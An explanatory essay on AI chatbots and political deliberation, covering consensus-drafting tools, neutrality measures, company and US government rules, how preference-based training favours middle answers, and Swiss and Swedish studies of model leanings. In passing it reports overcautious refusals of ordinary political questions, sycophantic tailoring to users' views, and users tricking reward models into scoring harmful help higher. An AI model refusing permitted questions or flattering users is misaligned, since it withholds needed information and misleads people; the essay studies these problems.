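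Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. People using the Habermas Machine never meet. This may help them speak frankly, but it gives them little chance to build the trust they may need to carry out whatever they agree on. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) question assumptions shared by ten projects that OpenAI funded to gather public input on AI, and suggest looking outside the technology industry for other forms of participation. The same OpenAI programme helped fund Fish and colleagues' research.

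Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what such a system produces, so experience might make them more or less willing.

### From five people to a thousand

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models that are now far behind the best available, and today's models can read thousands of opinions at once. Better models may not solve vagueness, though, and it may get worse as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 essay that seeking endorsement from a large, diverse group could produce short, bland statements.

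They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters together. People could inspect the statement at every level, which would make mistakes easier to find. But a view held by one person in ten might drop out at the first level and never reappear, so the final statement could still be bland.

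They also mention early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, the feature that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. They say it is an open question whether people would be as cooperative in a real political dispute. A party negotiating a law would have something to gain by misrepresenting its opinions, which the participants in the experiments did not.

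### What is lost when nobody asks

Reading and criticising drafts takes time, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that tries to save people the trouble by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. A system could go further and have a model predict what everyone would approve, without showing them anything.

Models can predict people's ratings well. In the abortion study, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the scale from 0 to 6, and it put about 87% of pairs of ratings in the right order. But it had each person's long written answers and their ratings of four other statements. A chatbot that answers a stranger's question about refugees has no such information about either camp. Tessler and colleagues also warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views,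 and suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them.

Even if a model predicts perfectly that someone would agree to a draft, that person hasn't consented to it. The person who wanted lower speed limits might have accepted the draft and still wanted the chance to argue with it. Criticism also gives the model information that wasn't in the original opinions, and people in the experiments preferred the statements revised in response to it.

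People can also mistake silence for consent when humans run the process. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) uses *apparent consensus* to describe a proposal passing although at least one party stood aside without supporting it. Suppose a committee has passed 50 proposals. Its records show that somebody stood aside on five and that everyone actively supported 20, but for the other 25 they show only that the proposal passed. The share with apparent consensus could then be anywhere from 10% (5/50) to 60% (30/50). If the records show only that all 50 passed, it could be anywhere from none to all of them.

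A chatbot has the same problem when it writes that "both sides can agree" on something. If both sides are in the conversation, it can ask each person to accept, reject or change the draft, then report who accepted it and what they still dispute. If they aren't, it could write, "Here is a proposal that might appeal to both camps, but I haven't seen evidence that either would accept it." The user can then show the draft to someone who disagrees with them and ask whether they would accept it.

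## Choose between a verdict, a compromise and an account of the views

People who ask a chatbot about politics may want to know what is true, how to vote, or why anyone disagrees with them. Many of them don't need a compromise that both sides would accept. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, even if only rarely, so a chatbot's default kind of answer affects a lot of people.

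Suppose a user asks, "Should our country tax carbon emissions?" A chatbot could answer in any of these forms:

| Form | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes. A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy, and the government can return the money to households." |
| Proposed compromise | "The country could start with a low tax, raise it on fixed dates and return the money in equal payments to everyone. That might meet the worries about household bills and bigger government, but I haven't seen evidence that both sides would accept it." |
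| Balanced account | "Supporters say polluters should pay for the damage they cause. Opponents say the tax hurts people who have to drive, and that factories may just move abroad. Most economists think it costs less than fuel economy rules, but that doesn't settle who should pay." |
| Help suited to the user's stated values | "You said you care most about people on low incomes. The tax alone would take a larger share of their income. With equal payments, many would get back more than they paid, because they usually spend less on energy than richer people do. So check what the proposal does with the money." |
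| Declining | "I'd rather not tell you which side to take. I can explain what the bill would do, or go through the arguments." |

### What each form is good for

A verdict is best when evidence can settle the question, or when the question is a moral one on which hardly anyone disagrees. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide, an answer Google quickly fixed. In *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, the political economist Andrew Hall uses this example to show what can go wrong when a company wants neutrality at any cost.

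The "yes" on the carbon tax is less secure. Economists can estimate what it costs to cut emissions, but not how much people today owe to people born in 2100. A chatbot can solve part of this problem by adding a condition: "If you want to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, yes." The user can then accept the economics and still reject the goal.

A proposed compromise is useful when people have to act together, as when a legislator's assistant is looking for a bill that could pass. It's less helpful to a student who wants to understand the dispute, because it leaves out the disagreement, and the student may assume the proposal already has support.

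When a question depends on values and the user hasn't said why they're asking, a balanced account is usually the safest choice. But it takes longer to read, and someone who wanted advice still has to work out what to do. The writer must also avoid false balance, so the account in the table gives the economists' view separately instead of treating it as one side's opinion.

A chatbot can often give advice without choosing the user's values for them. If someone asks whom to vote for, the chatbot could ask which issues matter most to them, then compare the candidates' records on them. The danger is that it will flatter the user by telling them what people with their values usually want to hear, instead of helping them reason from those values. The person worried about low incomes, for example, might have expected to oppose the tax. The chatbot should also rely on what the user has said, and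 not guess their politics from where they live.

Declining to answer makes sense when a request is harmful, or when a quiz allows only one of four answers and leaves no room for reasons. It's a poor response to most other political questions, because people may need the information. If a chatbot refuses to explain a tenant's rights because housing is controversial, the tenant may miss a deadline.

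Demanding a very short answer also makes a verdict more likely, because thirty words is barely enough for one argument. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested several models for the Washington Post with a 30-word limit on answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A critique, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, describes a rerun that gave similar results under the same instructions. The share of one-sided answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the test's instructions.

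### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no answer can be completely neutral politically, which would include a balanced account of the views. Moderate views are political positions too, so moving to the centre doesn't make an answer neutral. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its writer's intentions are hidden.

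There are technical obstacles as well. Training text has political leanings, and so do the people who rate a model's answers. Models also generate words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer. And like many voters, a model can look moderate on average because its extreme views on separate topics offset each other. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* finds that the small overall lean of 31 models hides such extreme views.

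None of this makes all answers equally biased. Fisher and colleagues agree, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They also accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which nobody justifies a policy by claiming that one way of life is better than another. They suggest eight ways to get closer to neutrality, at three levels:

- **A single answer.** The model can refuse, avoid the question by giving related information, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as biased.
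- **Everything one model does.** The developer can make it treat all users alike, make it mirror each user's own leanings, or publish an account of its biases.
- **All the models people use.** Companies can offer models with different leanings, so that users can compare them or choose one they like.

Each approach has a drawback. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model only replies that schools currently get 30%, it may seem to endorse that figure. Labelling a bias doesn't stop it from influencing people. A developer can't treat everyone alike and also mirror each person's views. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, warns that models with different politics could deepen polarisation if people choose the ones that agree with them, while models that all lean the same way could make society's opinions more uniform.

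It's also hard to decide which questions need several viewpoints. When Fisher and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of contested political questions, as the researchers wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for 68.8% of questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and avoided another 16.7%, although the researchers thought these questions deserved direct answers. That looks too cautious for questions about slavery or torture, but the declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which some people dispute, so the researchers' list of settled questions was partly a political judgement.

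### Equal approval

If neutrality is a matter of degree, writers need a way to measure it. One possible measure is how much a chatbot changes people's minds, but Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains why reducing this to zero would be a bad goal. Some facts ought to change people's minds, so a model trained to have no effect on how people planned to vote might hide good arguments or lie. In an experiment from early 2024, conversations with language models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Stray argues that this shift doesn't prove bias by itself, because bias depends on whether the models gave people good reasons or left out important information.

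Stray proposes *maximum equal approval* instead. On a controversial question, a neutral answer is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Suppose a writer has two drafts about the carbon tax:

| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
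| Second | 85% | 50% | 35 points |

Stray's definition favours the first draft. If there are equally many supporters and opponents, that draft also has slightly more approval overall (69% against 67.5%). If supporters make up 80% of the public, the second draft has more approval overall (78% against 69.6%), but the definition still favours the first because it gives both sides equal weight regardless of size.

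A small gap isn't enough. A draft with 40% approval on each side has no gap at all, but both sides like the first draft better. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the later study that Stray led, therefore uses two steps. The writer rejects any draft if another has more approval on one side and at least as much on the other. The drafts that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, and the writer picks the one with the smallest gap:

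neutral answer = the draft *y* on the frontier that minimises |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval. In theory, people can vary an answer in endless small ways, so some draft on the frontier should have exactly equal approval. But a writer has only a few drafts, and choosing the one with the smallest gap can give a bad result. If one draft gets 62% and 66%, and another gets 90% and 65%, both are on the frontier. The first has the smaller gap, but choosing it over the second lowers one side's approval by 28 points and raises the other's by only one. Choosing the draft whose lower figure is highest would avoid this. The researchers found that the two methods usually gave the same answers in their data, but a writer comparing two or three drafts should check both.

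The study asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on some of 20 contested issues, then had them rate AI answers. A score of 1 means that everyone strongly agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 0 means that everyone strongly disagreed. These are the average scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
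| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People on each side rated a balanced answer only 0.06 lower than one that argued entirely for their own position, and far higher than one that argued against it. The drop was much larger on some issues, with approval falling by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

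The participants rated answers to questions that other people had posted on Reddit, so they may have been more patient than someone seeking support for their own argument. Even so, developers who assume users will accept only agreement have good reason to reconsider.

### Does balance help the stronger side?

Suppose the law lets landlords evict tenants with a week's notice. A chatbot that only gives each side a paragraph does nothing to change the law, which benefits the landlords. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about wars, where a neutral country's inaction often benefits the stronger side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* cites the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon for the broader argument that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality.

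One of the study's three replies is that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. This reply holds for a small religious minority, but not for tenants in a city where they greatly outnumber landlords, because the rule then gives each landlord more weight than each tenant.

Another reply is that a neutral source is meant to keep both sides using it. If a chatbot openly favours tenants, landlords will go elsewhere, and the two groups will have less information in common. I think this is a strong reason to have some widely trusted chatbots. It doesn't show that every chatbot must be neutral, and the researchers don't claim it does.

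They also point out that people disagree about who has the power. In many political disputes both sides feel like the underdog, so a chatbot would have to decide which side has less power before it could decide whom to favour. This argument is less convincing for an eviction, where it's clear who can remove whom. The researchers accept that equal approval may not always be the right measure.

A writer can reduce the problem by explaining what happens if nothing changes, so that both sides can see that leaving the law alone is also a choice. In the eviction case, the writer would say how many people lose their homes under the current rule, how long they have to find new ones, and what a longer notice period would cost landlords.

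### What users perceive as slanted

The political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer worked with Hall on a study of how users perceive political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Participants compared pairs of anonymous answers, so company names couldn't sway them, and made 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

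On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans thought this of the models from all eight companies, and Democrats thought it of those from seven. People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they saw as the least slanted.

One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition on the grounds that execution allows no second chance. It left out victims' families and whether executions deter murder, and participants rated it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, its answer included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that states remain divided.

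Across the study, this instruction made people, especially Republicans, perceive less bias. They also rated the neutral answers higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model that had written them. Hall's later essay describes another round, with models released by late summer 2025, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people considered unslanted.

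### Is a trusted answer a better one?

Trust has some value, since people won't learn much from a source they refuse to read. It also has commercial value. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer said he saw a connection between how users perceive a model's answers and whether they come back. So a company could care a great deal about trust without caring whether the answers are right.

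The neutral instruction changed the models' tone as well as their arguments. Their answers more often included terms such as "complex", "balance" and "careful consideration". People may have liked the fuller arguments, but they may also have liked the cautious wording, which doesn't guarantee that an answer's numbers are correct.

People are also poor judges of whether an answer is fair to their opponents. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, participants thought an answer that argued only for their own side was about as fair as one that covered both, with agreement that the answer was fair differing by no more than 2% on average. Ratings from one side are therefore very weak evidence of fairness, and even when both sides rate an answer highly, they may have missed the same mistake.

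The researchers partly answer this by predicting that people will object when the other side's paragraph is misleading, so an answer that both sides approve of should contain fewer falsehoods. That's plausible where opponents know the subject well, but the study used questions about values, and the researchers say their prediction still needs testing. A simple test would be to write two equally balanced answers, put a false statistic in one, and see whether fewer people approve of it.

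Hall likewise warns that what users consider neutral may be wrong, and people may see a plain statement of facts as biased. So high approval on both sides is a good reason to choose one accurate account of a dispute over another, but not to soften a fact that one side dislikes.

### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic's rule comes closest to making the balanced account a default. Anthropic wants its model Claude to help people reach their own conclusions, and trains it to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It repeats the principle in instructions that accompany every conversation on its website. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised this approach as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against what it calls "woke AI". Under the rule, Claude should also be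 accurate, so treating viewpoints equally shouldn't mean treating true and false claims equally.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In a summary, OpenAI says its models should be objective by default and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in an earlier version, including one to present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum and one against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Users can override many of the defaults, so someone who asks for the best case against a carbon tax can get it without a matching case in favour.

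Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test from autumn 2025 in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. Google's Gemini was the only one that consistently refused to answer, on the ground that an AI has no political beliefs, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused often. One quiz asked for a rating of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, and nearly every chatbot either declined or gave both parties 50. Declining seems more honest, because 50 looks like a considered judgement when it's only the midpoint of the scale.

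At xAI, the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, have sometimes mattered more than any general principle. Musk has promised to make the company's model, Grok, politically neutral. But in July 2025, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic, and the next day he released a version that named low birth rates instead. Both answers are verdicts on a contested question, so the change replaced one side's view with another's.

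### The US government's rules

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and to show "ideological neutrality". Schaul quotes it as calling for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025, the government issued follow-up guidance requiring companies that sell models to agencies to measure political bias.

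A buyer can reasonably ask for a model that staff of any party can use, but the order's definition of bias is a problem. Its examples include the ideas of systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism", which conservatives often criticise. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that the definition favours the government's own position on contested issues. A model could follow it closely and still fail Stray's test, because liberals would be much less likely than conservatives to approve of its answers. A later government could keep the word "neutrality" and replace the examples with its own.

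From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The main justification was that broadcast frequencies were limited, so the market couldn't guarantee that people would hear every important argument. Critics said many stations avoided controversial issues so they wouldn't have to give every side airtime. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, partly because by then Americans had many more sources of news.

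There's no fixed limit on the number of chatbots, so the argument from scarcity is weaker today, although a few companies supply most of the popular ones. The critics' worry still applies, because a company that could lose a federal contract over a slanted answer, but not over a refusal, has a reason to make its model refuse. Agencies could guard against this by also checking how often a model declines ordinary questions, such as what a carbon tax would cost a family.

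## Know how training pulls a model towards the middle

A company can write rules about balance, but its model also learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. When those people disagree, the method of combining their choices can favour a middle answer even if nobody intended it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which answer the method favours.

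### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Suppose a developer pools many raters' choices between pairs of answers about immigration and fits a reward model to them. The model gives every answer *a* a score *r*(*a*), and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction of how often raters will choose *a* over *b*:

predicted share choosing *a* = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*)))

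The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal and a more lopsided one as the gap widens. It treats disagreement as noise, as if all the raters had the same tastes and sometimes made mistakes. But left-wing and right-wing raters may choose differently every time, and the reward model has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*.

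They prove that a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. For pooled comparisons, this amounts to:

Borda(*a*) = the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, averaged over every other answer *b*

The theorem is that *r*(*a*) is greater than *r*(*b*) exactly when Borda(*a*) is greater than Borda(*b*). This is because, in the best fit, each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, match its actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted share against every rival, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

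The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that if some answers come up more often than others, wins against them count for more. A real reward model also has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share. They describe a proof that a reward model that adds up weighted features can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Borda count never does that, so the theorem is only a rough guide to any particular chatbot.

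### A middle answer that one person in ten likes best

Suppose there are three draft answers about immigration, one from the left, one from the right and one in the middle, and the raters rank them like this:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Left | Middle | Right |
| 45% | Right | Middle | Left |
| 5% | Middle | Left | Right |
| 5% | Middle | Right | Left |

The middle answer beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so its Borda count is 0.55. The left and right answers each get 45% against the middle and 50% against each other, for an average of 0.475. The middle answer therefore scores highest, although only one rater in ten likes it best.

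There's a respectable case for this result, since the middle answer is also the median position and would beat either alternative in a vote. But we can't tell from the rankings whether the other 90% find it tolerable or hateful. If the raters could give marks out of 10, people on the left might give the left, middle and right answers 10, 8 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. They would make the same choice in every comparison either way. If both camps give the middle answer 8, its average is 8.2. If they give it 1, its average is 1.9, while the left and right answers each average about 5 (assuming that people who prefer the middle answer give the other two 5 and 4).

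Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average value from pooled comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

The next stage of training can turn this narrow lead into a large one. The fitted scores in the example differ by only about 0.2, which is enough to predict a 55–45 split. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

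old probability × exp(*β* × score)

where *β* sets how hard the training pushes. If the three answers start out equally likely, the model will give the middle one 38% of the time when *β* is 1, 79% of the time when it is 10, and 97% of the time when it is 20. An answer that one rater in ten liked best could become almost the only one that users see.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests that this could help explain why some models feel like "the safe average". Developers may also deliberately train for caution, but a model could become bland even if they don't.

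### When a majority's first choice loses

The middle answer in that example would at least win a vote, but Borda count can also pick an answer that would lose. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

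B gets the highest score, although most raters put A first, so A would beat either rival in a vote. If the answers lie on a line from A through B to C, A is also the median position. The middle that training favours therefore isn't always the median, which Galton or Black would have chosen.

B could still be the better answer, for instance if the 60% like it almost as much as A and the 40% detest A. But B can win even without such a reason. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still ranks first, because 90% of people prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

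In the 60–40 example, C decides the result even though nobody prefers it to B. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. The choice of drafts to show people, including near-copies, can therefore change what a model learns. Halpern and colleagues point out that models often produce many slightly reworded versions of one answer, and each extra copy of C would give B another easy win.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. With 100 raters, A would win if 21 of the 60 who like A best pretended to like B least. The union faced the same temptation with an arbitrator who always picked the midpoint. Hired raters, though, may not know which other answers are in the pool.

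Borda count also doesn't always favour the middle. With only two answers, it follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time, but poorer users could lose their chance of going to college.

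### Proposed remedies

Developers can take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already do this, which results in a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, that ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would then beat B in the 60–40 example, but the middle answer about immigration would still win because it has a majority against each rival.

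Other researchers want to keep the differences between raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few basic scoring functions and represents each rater as a mixture of them. It can place a new user after a handful of comparisons, but the developer has to record who made each choice during training. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a test of a related idea with 60 simulated raters. A third of them preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, a third preferred 60 to 90 words, and the rest wanted technical answers of 40 to 60 words. Scoring answers by each user's own preferences works very well when people disagree about length. On immigration, it could mean telling each camp what it already thinks, and it doesn't help anyone who has to write one answer for both.

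Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a mix of comparisons in which some raters had to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction applied to which choice. The answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers used each kind of comparison separately, so the method had detected that the mixed data lacked relevant information.

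The next step was to rank answers by the bottom of each range instead of the average. When users tried to trick the model into giving harmful help, the standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious version. The cautious version was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers (66% against 68%).

That result is good for safety, but on a political question the same caution would favour answers that no group strongly dislikes, which might push a model even further towards the middle. The method also learns from the same comparisons as before, so it can't distinguish a middle answer that people tolerate from one they hate.

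To do that, developers would need more information from raters. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who values broad approval would choose the first. A single comparison from each person can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one divided into two camps with strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 split. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons, or for the best of three answers, would recover the missing information. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. Raters could instead give marks out of 10, which seems more direct, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, much as Galton worried about cranks.

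Another approach works even when there is no single winner. A *maximal lottery* gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other answer or mixture would beat the lottery on average. If one answer beats every rival, it gets all the probability. In the war example, where each policy loses to one of the others by two to one, each policy gets a third. *Nash learning* trains a language model towards the same kind of mixture by making it compete against versions of itself.

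| Method | Immigration example | 60–40 example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons (Borda) | Middle | B |
| Majority vote on each pair (Copeland) | Middle | A |
| Maximal lottery | Middle | A |
| Personal scores | Each rater's favourite | A for 60%, B for 40% |

If a chatbot chose its answers by lottery, the mixture of answers across thousands of conversations would reflect the disagreement about the war, but each user would see only one confident recommendation.

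Some of this research is still far from everyday use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personal scores, Nash learning and maximal lotteries among the alternatives, but cautions that some of these connections aren't yet settled practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a smaller fix, an algorithm for simple reward models that contradicts unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method does.

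No rule for combining raters' choices can help if those choices don't reflect real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no stable preference between two answers, or no preference at all, but have to choose one anyway. Developers would need to find out how often this happens to know what they are averaging.

### Several acceptable answers and one winner

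Raters might also think that both answers are fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. A good answer could be 1957, if the question means the independence of Malaya, or 1963, if it means the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Training that keeps only the more popular date would discard a valid answer. They call this *preference-validity compression*.

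In a study of how often people accept more than one answer, 20 Malaysians judged AI-written answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of its three answers as acceptable or not instead of choosing between them. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people.

The 79% is less impressive than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. Accepting answers at random at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved answers. On the stricter test, all three people accepted at least two of the answers for 21.5% of prompts, only slightly more than the roughly 18% expected by chance. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because many of them explained sensibly why a less popular answer was also good.

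If the most accepted answer wins each prompt, the answers in position A appear well ahead, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. But the three positions reached a majority about equally often, A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Some of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they can't show that a chatbot would stop giving these answers. In principle, a reward model could give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores. Still, their design suggests a simple improvement, which is to ask raters whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better. In the immigration example, this would show whether 90% of people find the middle answer acceptable. It might sometimes keep a middle answer from being discarded, too. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at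 work, the discarded answer weighed moral principle against the person's career.

### How models voted in 48 Swiss referendums

The theory predicts that training can favour middle answers. Researchers who test finished chatbots often find centrist results, but these can have several causes.

In Barmettler's June 2026 Swiss study, the eight models looked left-wing on a questionnaire but more centrist on 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, they agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with the Social Democrats 22 points less than with Die Mitte, which was the best match for five of the eight. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it would favour on the referendums.

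Two of the models voted no almost regardless of the proposal. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 and Mistral's model on 8. Barmettler separated the proposals that would have changed the law in a progressive direction from those that would have changed it in a conservative one:

| Model | Voted no on progressive proposals | Voted no on conservative proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral | 78% | 88% |

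Barmettler takes this as reluctance to change anything, not as support for either side. That reluctance could easily look like centrism. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that answers no to nearly everything will often disagree with them, regardless of how it would answer questions about their aims.

The models may not even have a settled preference for the status quo, since that shouldn't depend on the language of the proposals. Those votes were in German. When Mistral's model read the same proposals in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, it voted yes on 82% of those it answered, up from 17% in German. It refused 42% of the Romansh requests, so the 82% is based on about 28 votes. Grok's yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it read the full official text, including both sides' arguments, instead of a short summary, though only seven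 votes changed.

The other six models voted yes about as often as no, so a habit of voting no doesn't explain their shift. Memory might explain some of it. OpenAI's model voted with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 referendums, and it may have read about the results during training. Barmettler argues that remembering results wouldn't make a model agree with a particular party, but it would if that party was usually on the winning side. For models with known release dates, Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the public on later referendums, which is some evidence against memory. But two of those models had only eight later votes each, so a moderate drop would have been hard to detect.

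### What a Swedish average leaves out

The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues, from September 2026, used writing tasks instead of votes. They combined their 107 proposals with 77 tasks, such as essays, speeches and tweets, and three ways of wording the request, and collected 148,302 responses from the six models. Grok's mildly negative score on a third legal gender came from these texts:

| Kind of text | Number | Points each | Total |
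|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly supportive | 11 | +2 | +22 |
| Supportive | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neutral | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | 17 | −1 | −17 |
| Strongly opposed | 20 | −2 | −40 |
| All | 74 | | −34 |

The score is −34 / 74 = −0.459, leaving out three refusals. A model that wrote 40 neutral texts and 34 mildly opposed ones would have the same score. Reporting the standard deviation alongside the average would reveal the difference, since it is about 1.3 for Grok's texts and 0.5 for the imaginary model's. Reporting the number of each kind of text would be better still.

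The imaginary chatbot always stays close to neutral, while Grok might give one user a speech entirely in favour and another a letter entirely against, and neither user would know what the other had received.

The wording of the requests probably affected the scores too. One request the researchers give as an example of neutral wording is for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which practically invites a supportive answer. When the request was neutral, no model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of its texts, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 of them and DeepSeek for 38. The proposals include both lowering taxes and introducing a wealth tax, so a model that supported whatever it was asked to write about would look moderate overall, like the voters whose strong views offset each other.

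When the researchers compared the six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, the Social Democrats were closest to every model, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

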